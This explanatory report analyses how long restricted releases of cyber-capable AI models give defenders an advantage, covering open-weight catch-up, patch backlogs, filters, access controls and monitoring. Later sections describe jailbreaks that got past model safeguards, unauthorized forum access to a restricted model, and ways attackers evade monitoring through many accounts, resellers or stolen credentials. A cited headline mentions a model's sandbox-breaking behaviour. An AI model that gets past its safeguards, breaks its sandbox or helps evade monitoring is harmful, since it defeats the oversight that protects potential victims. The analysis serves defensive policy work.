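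The July results could not settle whether open-weight models would repeat April's big jump, and AISI said so. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, had already argued in June that it was no longer possible to keep these capabilities from malicious users. That was premature, because the best open-weight model at the time was at most level with closed models from February. Within about two months, GLM-5.3 had made the argument much stronger.

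Anthropic accepted that the head start was over on 29 September, when Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Anthropic sells restricted models, so it has something to gain from calling a free one dangerous, but Epoch AI's scores point the same way. Those scores still put GLM-5.3 five points below Mythos Preview, and *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes the two as near each other rather than equal. If the test is full equivalence, the better example is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos Preview's successor in AISI's simulated networks. Each successful attack there cost about $42, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026).

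These two releases give an early and a late date for the end of the head start over Mythos Preview. The intervals below are counted from the day Anthropic opened its Mythos models to each group of defenders, taking 28 August as GLM-5.3's release date.

| Defenders, and when access began | Until GLM-5.3 | Until Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| First Glasswing members, 7 April | 143 days | 211 days |
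| About 150 further members, 2 June | 87 days | 155 days |
| Enterprise customers, through Claude Security, 21 August | 7 days | 75 days |
| Applicants to the three-tier programme, 6 October | None | 29 days |

The figures are approximate because some launch partners had the model a few weeks before April, and some later members must have started after the announcement. They also leave out OpenAI's programme, through which many defenders had a comparable model by May. Even so, the first members had a head start of about five to seven months, a little less than the eight that Ee and Kraprayoon's reading of past trends would have suggested. Some security professionals had to wait until October, when an open-weight model of nearly the same skill was already on the internet.

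So the premise that nobody can permanently withhold the capability holds for software flaws at the April 2026 level. The leading models have improved since then. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both score 171 on Epoch AI's index, 11 points above GLM-5.3, and AISI wrote in December that the gap had broadly held since July. A developer may therefore always have some capability that others lack, though that capability would change every few months.

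### Theft and leaks

There is no trend from which to estimate when a model will be stolen. The parameters of Meta's language model LLaMA leaked in 2023, about a week after Meta announced that it would share them with approved researchers, but a well-guarded model might never leak. Theft is better treated as a risk that accumulates over time. If a thief had a 2% chance each month of taking a model's parameters, the chance of at least one theft would be about 10% over five months and 22% over a year.

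Given these numbers, theft is a minor threat to a head start that an open-weight release will end in five months anyway. Theft matters far more to a developer that plans to withhold a capability for years, and even more if the thief is a state that won't reveal what it has, because nobody else would know the head start was over.

A competitor can also copy a model by distillation, without stealing it. This requires only one or more accounts, so restricting access to a small coalition makes distillation harder as a side effect. But the restriction doesn't stop anyone from distilling a less restricted model that is nearly as good.

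### Independent discovery

A withheld finding stays secret only until someone else discovers it. In a well-documented case from theoretical computer science, OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026.

The hypothesis concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT. Each condition in the problem involves three variables that can be true or false, and the task is to find out whether some choice of values satisfies every condition. Trying all the choices always works, but n variables allow 2ⁿ of them, so each extra variable doubles the work. Better methods reduced the rate of growth without changing its kind. The hypothesis held that this was unavoidable: for some constant c greater than zero, every method would need at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest problems. An algorithm refutes it if the exponent grows more slowly than n. If the exponent were the square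 root of n, for instance, 10,000 variables would need about 2¹⁰⁰ steps instead of 2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰. (That is still far too many to carry out, and the square root is only an illustration.)

OpenAI released its refutation on 26 October, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026), and Anthropic then posted its own. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model had found the core of the algorithm on 16 October without human input. If Anthropic had decided that day to keep the result secret, OpenAI's release would have made it public ten days later. OpenAI may already have had its proof on 16 October, since it must have had it for some time before publishing, and Anthropic would have had no way to tell.

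Computer scientist Fortnow (2026) notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs within days of the result becoming public. Knowing that a result exists, and roughly how it works, removes most of the difficulty.

Ten days can't be taken as typical, because the two companies have models of similar strength, trained on much the same scientific literature, and 3-SAT is one of the best-known problems in the field. Coincidences also attract attention, while a discovery that only one company has made provides no gap to measure. Still, the two laboratories reached the same hard result at nearly the same time, and they had also found the same cryptographic weaknesses separately, so a long monopoly on any single finding looks unlikely. A laboratory several months behind might not have found the algorithm in October.

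The risk may be greater for a withheld list of software flaws, because anyone can use a comparable model to search the same open-source code. A developer who delays patching a known flaw has to assume that OpenAI's customers, and since August anyone who has downloaded GLM-5.3, might be searching the same code.

### Attempts to slow the spread

An open-weight developer can hold back part of a dual-use capability, as Moonshot did when it removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Kimi K3 had scored 33%.

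Filtering doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. If the extra failures were the hardest tasks, filtering may have removed some of the most dangerous skill. But it removed only about a sixth of the improvement that the new model would otherwise have gained over its predecessor, 9.5 of 57.5 points. Most of the skill evidently came from elsewhere. A model that writes and understands code very well can work out a good deal about breaking it without having studied attacks.

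AISI's tests support the second reading. The filtered model performed about as well as Mythos 5 and refused none of the tasks, and the testers didn't have to modify it or bypass any safeguards. An unfiltered version might have matched a newer closed model, in which case Moonshot gave defenders some extra weeks or months. Nobody can tell how many from a test score alone. People who have the parameters can also try to train the missing material back in, and the 81% doesn't measure how well that would work.

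American companies have tried to slow their rivals by blocking distillation. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a Chinese commentary on Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro, describes how Chinese developers then went more than two months without a major model, which led some people to conclude that they had depended on copying. The lull is weak evidence of this, because Chinese companies were still releasing models in those months, mostly smaller ones built for speed and low cost. Moonshot then released Kimi K3.1 Pro despite the new defences, which 佘 considers the plainest counterexample. Moonshot had earlier credited Kimi K3's progress to its own changes in model design. Distillation may still help a developer catch up faster.

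A shortage of advanced chips may explain why Chinese developers remain months behind instead of level. That delay is of some use to defenders, but the measured lag already includes it. Pukar Hamal, who runs the company SecurityPal AI, told Axios in June that China lacked both the chips and the data to build a competitive frontier model, but GLM-5.3 appeared less than two months later.

Voluntary restraint is also weak because filtering by one company delays attackers only if the others filter too. The open-weight date O is the earliest of many dates, one for each developer that might publish. In the same autumn that Moonshot removed attack material from its training data, people could already download a Z.ai model trained to find flaws.

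## Whether defenders can use the head start

A head start protects people only if defenders repair their systems before it ends. After a model flags a possible flaw, people still have to check it, report it, write a patch and install the patch on every affected machine. The first Glasswing members had roughly five to seven months to do this. Over about the same period, Anthropic scanned open-source programs, and maintainers patched only a small share of the flaws it found.

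### From discovery to an installed patch

The May counts below come from eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*, and the November counts come from Anthropic's dashboard. Each percentage is a share of all possible flaws on the date of the count.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed as real, any severity | 1,726 (7.5%) | 6,009 (15.8%) |
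| Reported to maintainers, some without a check | 1,596 (6.9%) | 5,087 (13.4%) |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 (0.4%) | 629 (1.7%) |

Early coverage focused on the bottom row. Schneier wrote that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws, and suspected that something was wrong with the data. About five months after the launch, VulnCheck counted 202 fixes for 26,153 findings, or 0.8%. Counting fixes against all findings makes maintainers look slower than they are, because they can't patch flaws that nobody has reported to them. Of the flaws Anthropic had reported, maintainers had patched 6% by May and 12% by November. They also seem to fix the most serious flaws first. By 22 May they had patched 75 of the 530 reported flaws that Anthropic counted as high or critical, but only 22 of the other 1,066.

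In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most of the reports were less than 90 days old, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and many maintainers were already overloaded. The first reason no longer applies to the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, because maintainers had had more than five months to deal with them by 2 November. Even if all 629 patches were for those flaws, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of them. Anthropic also wrote in May that a severe flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but that average presumably covers only flaws that already had patches.

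Findings wait longest to be checked and to be patched. Outside firms had reviewed only 17% of the possible flaws by November, and Anthropic calls this step the limit on its reporting. The number of reported flaws without a known patch rose from 1,499 in May to 4,458 in November. Maintainers were patching about three a day while Anthropic was reporting about 21. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog even if no new reports arrived. The true position is probably somewhat better, since Anthropic misses some patches and some of the reports are false alarms. But faster checking alone would mostly move findings from the queue for checking to the queue for patching.

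Maintainers had replied to 3,635 of the 5,087 reports, so in most cases they knew about the problem. Many are volunteers, and they were already dealing with large numbers of poor AI-generated bug reports. Anthropic has added to the work by reporting some flaws more than once. Its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three of the dashboard's totals fell between October and November because many of its reported findings were duplicates.

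Companies that own their code can move much faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, customers used it with Claude Opus 4.7, a public model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws, over three times as many as open-source maintainers are known to have patched by November. Anthropic attributes the difference to these companies fixing their own code without having to go through volunteers. It did not publish how serious the flaws were, so many may have been easy to fix. Large open-source projects can also keep up. The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has many paid developers, and its maintainers patched more than a thousand flaws in October, according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

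Anthropic's count stops when a maintainer releases a patch, so it doesn't show how many machines have installed it. Firefox downloads its updates automatically and needs only a restart to install them. Companies are slower because they often test a patch first, in case it crashes their systems, and many patches require them to take a system offline. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that installs updates in waves, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a company's computers and forces a restart on day 11. That is probably faster than usual. Medical devices and industrial control systems often have to wait for a scheduled maintenance period, or for the manufacturer if no one else can change their software.

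### How a patch helps attackers

A patch changes the faulty part of a program, so anyone who compares the old version with the new one can see roughly where the flaw was. The patch protects people who install it but increases the danger for everyone who hasn't. For a long time the danger grew slowly, because only a few specialists could turn a patch into a working attack. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft released the patch that would have stopped it. In 2020 the security company Mandiant looked at 25 flaws that had been exploited after disclosure, and found that attackers had taken a month or more to exploit 16 of them.

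*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how much an AI model shortens this work. Researchers at Anthropic gave Mythos Preview the public information about 21 flaws in the core of Windows that Microsoft had patched in January and February. After 31 minutes the model had written its first program that triggered one of the flaws and crashed the test computer. Within six hours it had done the same for 18 of the 21 flaws. It went on to write eight full exploits, each of which went beyond a crash and gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine. The average cost was about $2,000. The slowest exploit took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). A company using Windows Autopatch would not have received the update on any of its computers by then.

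The results for Firefox were similar, although Mozilla is unusually quick to patch. Its developers work in public, so a fix appears in the source code before users get the new version. The median gap was 19 days for the 18 patches in the test. Mythos Preview wrote exploits for eight of the 18, the first in just under an hour.

Companies also need to reconsider which patches they install first. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited. Mythos Preview produced crashes for 13 of those and a full exploit for one that Microsoft had put in its lowest category. An IT department that followed the ratings would have left that patch until last.

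The test does not show how soon a real attack would follow a patch. The Windows flaws are useful only to an attacker who can already run programs on the computer, and the Firefox exploits worked against one browser component running on its own. An attacker also has to find victims, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. But writing the exploit, which used to be the step that most needed scarce experts, now takes hours.

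While only defenders have a strong model, most attackers need days or weeks to turn a patch into an exploit. Once attackers have an equivalent model, they need only hours. A coalition that releases thousands of patches in the last weeks of its head start could therefore leave a hospital that installs them slowly worse off than if it had released them in the first weeks. Even during the head start, protection is incomplete, because some of Anthropic's public models, with their safeguards off, could also write a few of the Firefox exploits. According to The Record, Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), has told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates to install across all their systems.

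### A model of the trade-off

A developer usually has to choose between giving a few defenders a long head start and giving many defenders a short one. A simple formula shows how the choice depends on the speed of repair:

share protected = c(1 − e^(−L/τ))

Here c is the share of systems whose defenders have access to the capability, L is the length of the head start, and τ is the average time a repair takes, from discovery to installation. The formula assumes that an unrepaired system has the same chance of being repaired each month. After a head start of length L, a fraction e^(−L/τ) of the systems whose defenders have access are still unrepaired. If the head start is as long as the average repair, defenders repair about 63% of those systems.

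Suppose a coalition covers 40% of systems and has a 6.5-month head start, while a wider programme covers 80% but starts later and has only three months. These numbers are illustrative, except the 6.5 months, which is close to what the first Glasswing members had.

| Average repair time | Coalition (c = 0.4, L = 6.5 months) | Wider access (c = 0.8, L = 3 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 40% | 80% |
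| 3 months | 35% | 51% |
| 12 months | 17% | 18% |
| 36 months | 7% | 6% |

When repairs are quick, both groups fix nearly every system they can reach, so the programme that reaches more systems protects more. As repairs slow down, the coalition benefits more from its extra months, and it protects as many systems as the other programme when the average repair takes about 21 months. At that pace the choice hardly matters, because either arrangement leaves about nine in ten systems unprotected.

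The formula contains L and τ only as a ratio, so halving the repair time has the same effect as doubling the head start. With repairs averaging 12 months, either change would raise the coalition's share from 17% to 26%. A developer has little control over L, which depends on its rivals, but it can pay people to check findings and write patches. In May, Anthropic partnered with Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, to help maintainers process bug reports. On this model, such support may help defenders more than another month of exclusive access.

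The weakest assumption is that τ stays the same when more people get access. If twice as many organisations search the same open-source programs, the same volunteers receive more reports, many of them duplicates. If that raised the average repair time from three months to six, wider access would protect 31% of systems, while the coalition, still at three months, would protect 35%. Some maintainers have already asked Anthropic to slow down. The added workload is a good reason not to let everyone scan popular open-source projects at once, but it doesn't apply to a company that searches its own code and has its own engineers to fix it. An AI developer can widen access for that purpose without adding much to the maintainers' queue.

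### Fixes to shared software

So far c has included only the systems whose own defenders have the model, but a coalition member's fixes also protect outsiders who install them. If such fixes raise the coalition's c from 0.4 to 0.6, the coalition protects 53% of systems when repairs average three months and 25% when they average 12 months. Both figures are higher than the table's figures for wider access.

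But the wider programme includes the same software companies, so its c should also rise, though it has less room to rise. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 gives 57% and 20%. On those assumptions, wider access is still better for quick repairs, but the coalition is now clearly better for slow ones.

How much shared fixes raise c depends on what else a system runs. An updated browser doesn't protect a hospital if an attacker can get in through a booking program that nobody has examined. Schneier on Security argued in April that fifty companies, however well chosen, could not replace the whole research community. Mythos Preview probably worked best on widely used software, which would have been common in its training data, and worst on medical devices, industrial control systems and the software of regional banks. Few people in the first Glasswing group specialised in those. An attacker who knew such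 a system well could still use a similar model to find its flaws. The article recommended also giving access to specialists, such as experts in medical device security. Under the formula, they would raise c more than another browser company would.

### Software, cryptography and biology

Repair times vary far more between types of capability than between software companies. The table gives a rough range for each type and the response that range favours if the developer cares only about security.

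| Capability | What defenders have to do | Rough repair time | Response favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in software that updates itself | Write a patch and send it out | Weeks | Staged release with early, wide access |
| Finding flaws in medical and industrial devices | Wait for the manufacturer, then for maintenance | Many months or longer | Restricted coalition that includes the manufacturers |
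| Breaking cryptography | Replace an algorithm in every system that uses it | Years | Non-release of the method, with an early public warning |
| Designing dangerous viruses | Develop, make and distribute vaccines or treatments | Many months, once the virus is known | Non-release, or access for a few vetted laboratories |

In cryptography, defenders mainly need a warning, and a warning can reach everybody at once. That puts c close to 1 even if no outsider ever uses the model. But repairs are so slow that only a long head start helps much. If repairs took five years on average, a six-month head start would protect about 10% of systems and a two-year one about 33%. Each extra month protects nearly as many systems as the one before, so it makes sense to give the warning on the first day and withhold the method for as long as possible.

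A head start is less useful to defenders in biology than in software. A maintainer can fix a flaw in a program before anyone attacks it, but a vaccine maker usually has to know which virus it is working against. The first Covid-19 vaccines were ready about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, which was exceptionally fast, and many countries waited much longer for supplies. Public health agencies can use a head start to improve monitoring, ventilation and stocks of protective equipment, but they don't need a virus-designing model for these. Giving such a model to thousands more biologists would add little protection and create many more chances for misuse. A few laboratories may need it to test vaccines or to recognise dangerous changes in a virus, as health laboratories did with H5N1, so access should be very narrow but not necessarily ruled out.

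For ordinary software, whether defenders can use the head start depends on who they are. Early, wide access helps a company that writes and updates its own programs much more than it helps a water utility whose pumps run on software that nobody has updated in years.

### Whether disclosure makes vendors faster

A developer that withholds its findings also gives up the option of speeding up repairs by embarrassing the company responsible. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) used records from CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon, and from SecurityFocus to compare how quickly vendors patched public flaws and flaws that were still private. Disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. If that likelihood stayed constant over time, an average wait of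 ten weeks would fall to about four.

Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws, and more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not disclosed. Open-source vendors were quicker than closed-source ones. The results were consistent with another public data set.

The finding supports publication deadlines like Anthropic's 90 days, which keep a flaw private at first but make it clear to the vendor that it will be published. It counts against keeping a list of software flaws secret indefinitely. But the data are from 2001 to 2003, according to The Shape of Code (2016), a blog that replotted them. Pressure also works much less well on a volunteer with 40 reports waiting than on a vendor that could fix a flaw sooner but has chosen to do something else. Much of the backlog is now in open-source projects, which were the quicker group in the study.

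Publishing an exploit differs from disclosing that a flaw exists. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes a study by Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute of 473 flaws that attackers had used. The study found that releasing an exploit before a patch existed gave criminals a critical head start and did not make companies treat the fix as more urgent. Because it covered only exploited flaws, it can't show how often early publication does no harm. The two studies are compatible because a deadline can hurry a vendor without anyone publishing a working exploit, though the vendor's eventual patch now gives attackers much of the information they need.

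Arora and colleagues measured only the time until a vendor released its patch, so their result doesn't cover how long customers took to install it. Many of the attacks in the autumn of 2026 succeeded because organisations had neglected routine work such as installing patches.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 3 November Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, warned that Britain might face an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents in the coming months. Suppliers were finding and fixing far more flaws than before, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attackers exploiting them. Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

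The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because the attackers in the second did not rely on newly discovered flaws. They used software, originally built for authorised security tests, that lets an AI model carry out an attack largely by itself. They ran it on cheap open models or on model access bought from illegal resellers. The best-known of these tools, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. Security companies were tracking the same rise in AI-assisted attacks, according to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026).

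None of the weaknesses was new, and the NCSC wrote that established good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. Its examples were a forgotten access key and an unprotected interface between programs. Either might once have gone unnoticed for years, but an AI agent can now find it in minutes. Deleting an old key doesn't require Mythos, and a few weeks of careful security maintenance would probably have helped the typical victim that autumn more than a place in Glasswing.

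The head start may still have mattered. The NCSC can describe only the attacks that somebody noticed, and it said that the current tools are noisy and easy to detect. Its figures would be much less likely to include a foreign intelligence service quietly using an unknown flaw. Good practice also includes installing patches promptly, and once a Glasswing member fixes a flaw, that flaw becomes a known weakness on any machine whose owner ignores the update. The rise began within weeks of GLM-5.3's release, which suggests a link, but the NCSC blamed resellers as well as open models, and the attack tools might have caused a rise even with older models.

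David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automatic defences are not yet reliable. If he is right, defenders will have to rely for a while on measures that work even if a patch doesn't arrive in time. Anthropic recommended several in May, including safer default settings, two-factor authentication, and detailed logs that help staff notice an intruder. These measures also protect organisations outside the coalition, and anyone can adopt them without a developer's permission.

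On 1 December, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) told all organisations to reconsider their risk. Two AI models had just solved the hardest simulated network AISI had built, and the testers had planted no flaws in it. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the agency advised IT teams to install patches within hours and expose fewer systems to the internet. Few hospitals can patch a scanner within hours, especially when only the manufacturer can change its software, but most could disconnect it from the public internet within a week. That would also make undiscovered flaws harder to exploit.

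## Whether restrictions keep attackers out

Restricting a model protects a hospital only while attackers have no equivalent model and can't get into the restricted one, whereas taking a scanner off the public internet protects the hospital whichever model they have. Five barriers can keep attackers out, and staged release, restricted coalitions and non-release each rely on a different combination of them.

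| Barrier | Responses that rely on it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Protection of the model's parameters | All three, and non-release almost entirely | A thief or an insider copies the model |
| Identity checks | Restricted coalition, trusted-access programme | Somebody steals, lends or sells an approved account |
| Limits on what a vetted user may ask | Trusted-access programme, products built on a restricted model | A user with real permission turns the model on a target they have no right to attack |
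| Filters on the public version | Last step of a staged release | A jailbreak gets the model to answer despite its safeguards |
| Monitoring after the fact | Every response that gives outsiders hosted access | The developer keeps no records, or can't connect the requests that make up an attack |

The public can use Claude Fable 5 without proving any professional purpose, so keeping attackers out depends mostly on its filters. Glasswing members used a model with the cybersecurity filters lifted, and protection depended mainly on which members were chosen and how carefully they guarded their accounts. Under non-release, the developer has no customers to check, but a single theft of the model defeats the restriction.

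### Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of unauthorized users in a private online forum had used Mythos Preview regularly since 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. Bloomberg's source was an unnamed person familiar with the matter, who backed the account with screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The source said the group had not used the model for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no indication that the activity had spread further.

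The restriction failed at once, though nobody has linked an attack to the group. According to Anthropic, the weak point was a supplier's systems, so people who weren't on the list of invited members could also reach the model. Anthropic said it was investigating a report, rather than an intrusion it had detected, which suggests that its monitoring had missed the group for two weeks. People who use a hacking model for everyday tasks are hard to spot, though, because their requests don't look like an attack.

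### Testing Fable 5's filters

In June Anthropic released Fable 5, the successor to that model, to the public with filters. These are separate, smaller AI systems that read the exchange and stop Fable 5 from answering when they detect a dangerous request. According to Anthropic, in the weeks before the launch the US government, AISI, private testing organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to get past the safeguards. They were mainly looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that lets someone use the model as if it had no safeguards. Lesser jailbreaks unblock one kind of answer or work only in particular circumstances.

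Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that an external bug bounty, which rewarded people for reporting bypasses, produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. The outside testing organisations had also found none for long tasks, although AISI made progress towards one in a brief first round. Another partner sent single harmful requests about planning attacks, writing exploits and evading detection. Fable 5 complied with none of them, even when the partner added one of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. AISI's partial success is more informative than this result because a real attacker would keep trying after one message.

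Finding no universal jailbreak in a thousand hours of testing is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If testers found one every 333 hours on average, they would have a 5% chance of finding none in 1,000 hours. At the same rate, attackers who put in 10,000 hours between them would expect to find about 30. Hours are a crude measure because skill varies so much. According to The Decoder, AISI developed a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in only six hours, and it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

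AISI reported in December 2025 that it could get past the safeguards of every system it tested. Computer Weekly reported that the time AISI needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over successive models, so safeguards were improving. Anthropic expects someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 too, and doubts that any developer can currently make a model fully resistant. People can phrase a request in endless ways, so nobody can test them all.

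People claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 within days of its launch. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes one such claim by an AI hacker, which Anthropic said was not a real jailbreak. Amazon researchers found the bypass that led to the government's June directive. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases.

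Anthropic wrote that, as of 30 June, nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. It added that researchers at the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic had an interest in reporting this assessment because it wanted to sell the model again, but the government did lift its controls.

The dispute was partly about what counts as a serious jailbreak, so Anthropic and its Glasswing partners drafted a scale from 0 to 4. A jailbreak scores higher if it takes attackers well beyond their existing tools, works for many kinds of attack, needs little skill to use and is easy to obtain. If it adds nothing to existing tools, it scores 0 regardless of the other factors. A jailbreak can therefore become less serious as those tools improve, even if no one fixes it. One that unlocked Mythos Preview's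 level of skill would have been alarming in June, but since August attackers have been able to download GLM-5.3, which nearly matches that level.

Outside testing has been less consistent since then. Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that Anthropic did not give AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before its release, although the institute had been able to test Mythos 5. Developers can automate some of the search for jailbreaks. OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of chip time looking for them in GPT-5.6, according to Forkast. But a developer that runs its own search also decides how much of the result to publish.

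### Defence in depth and data retention

Anthropic expects some jailbreaks to succeed, so it combines several imperfect safeguards, an approach known as defence in depth. It trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, uses filters to catch what the model fails to refuse, controls who has access, and reviews past use for signs of an attack. The filters don't have to block everything if they make a jailbreak slow and difficult enough for Anthropic to notice the person working on it.

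Suppose monitoring has a 2% chance of recognising any single request as part of an attack. If an attacker needs 100 requests, monitoring will raise at least one alarm about 87% of the time. An attacker who spreads the requests evenly over 50 accounts faces the same chance of an alarm, but each alarm exposes an account that made only two requests. To find the other 49 accounts, the developer has to compare requests made on different days by apparently different customers, which it can't do if it deletes each request immediately.

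For this reason Anthropic began keeping all requests and answers on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, including those sent through other companies' cloud services. It promised not to train models on the data, to log every time a person looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. Under its earlier terms with many business customers, Anthropic kept nothing. CX Today's *Fable 5's Double Exposure* reports that Microsoft restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers reviewed the new rule, and mentions a possible two-year hold on flagged content.

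Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was testing a system to detect patterns of misuse across related requests without retaining customers' data. The system would send OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal. Within weeks, Anthropic announced its own alternative in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. A business can store the data logs in its own cloud account, where Anthropic's automated systems analyse them, and any warnings go to the customer's staff for review.

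This should work well when a criminal has stolen a bank's login, because the bank wants to know. It works badly if the customer is the attacker, since a front company would receive the warnings about its own activity, so it matters a great deal who may use the scheme. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says that as of November the 30-day rule was still the default, and that eligible organisations could use the Fable models with no retention until the new scheme was ready for them. Filters still check those customers' requests as they arrive, but by Anthropic's own reasoning, checking each request separately isn't enough to catch the most sophisticated misuse. Anthropic therefore accepted a gap in its monitoring to keep those customers.

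### The cost to honest users

At launch, Fable 5's filters sent part of the work to the older model in under 5% of sessions. Because attackers are rare, nearly all of these sessions must have belonged to honest users. If 10 sessions in 10,000 were attacks and the filters interrupted 500, at least 490 of the interrupted sessions would have been harmless.

The filters burden some users much more than others. Someone drafting a contract may never trigger one, but at launch Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry requests to the older model. For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories.

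| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models miss | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests, block a large share |
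| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, with some mistakes |

The blocks in the last two rows come from what Anthropic calls a safety margin. Anthropic sets the filters to stop requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through, and it made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Many users complained that the safeguards were too broad. The new filter that followed the Amazon report flagged harmless requests even more often during routine coding and debugging.

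Filters block far fewer harmless requests when dangerous requests look different from ordinary ones. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an earlier filter against universal jailbreaks that increased refusals by only 0.38%. In software security, the two kinds of request often look the same. Even so, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as the previous model's. If that holds up, many of the earlier blocks gave no extra protection.

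A better filter can't do much for the professional tester in the second row, who needs identity verification instead. Verification carries a different risk, because a check that wrongly approves a criminal may give them weeks of access, whereas a filter that wrongly stops a tester wastes an afternoon of the tester's time.

### Resold access

An identity check establishes who opened an account, which may not be the person using it. Martin writes that some of the attackers the NCSC described in November got access to models through "illegal API resellers". A reseller holds accounts with the developer and sells other people the use of its API, the interface through which software sends requests to a model. The developer sees the reseller's name on every request, so a buyer it has banned, or would never have approved, can still use the model.

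A criminal who buys resold access to a public model still faces its filters and needs a jailbreak for the most dangerous requests, though not for ones that look like routine security work. Resale does weaken monitoring, because one account may carry requests from many unrelated buyers, and if the company closes that account, they move to another. Martin does not say which companies' models the resellers were offering, or that anyone had resold a restricted one.

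Attackers can also use stolen accounts. Anthropic wrote in September that some of the misuse it had seen in previous months involved credentials stolen from business customers. OpenAI now requires individuals in its access programme to use hardware keys, which make such theft harder but do less to stop an approved customer from selling access.

### A few members or many

Each new member gives attackers one more way in, but the number of break-ins is only part of the risk. It also matters how long an intruder stays. A rough measure is

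exposure = n × p × d

where n is the number of accounts, p is the chance that an attacker gets into any one of them in a year, and d is the number of days before somebody notices. Take a 1 in 1,000 chance per account and 14 days to notice, about as long as the forum group had been using Mythos Preview when Bloomberg reported it. With 50 accounts, attackers would have the model for 0.7 days in an average year. With 5,000 they would have it for 70 days, and the developer would need to catch each intruder within about three and a half hours to do as well as the small coalition.

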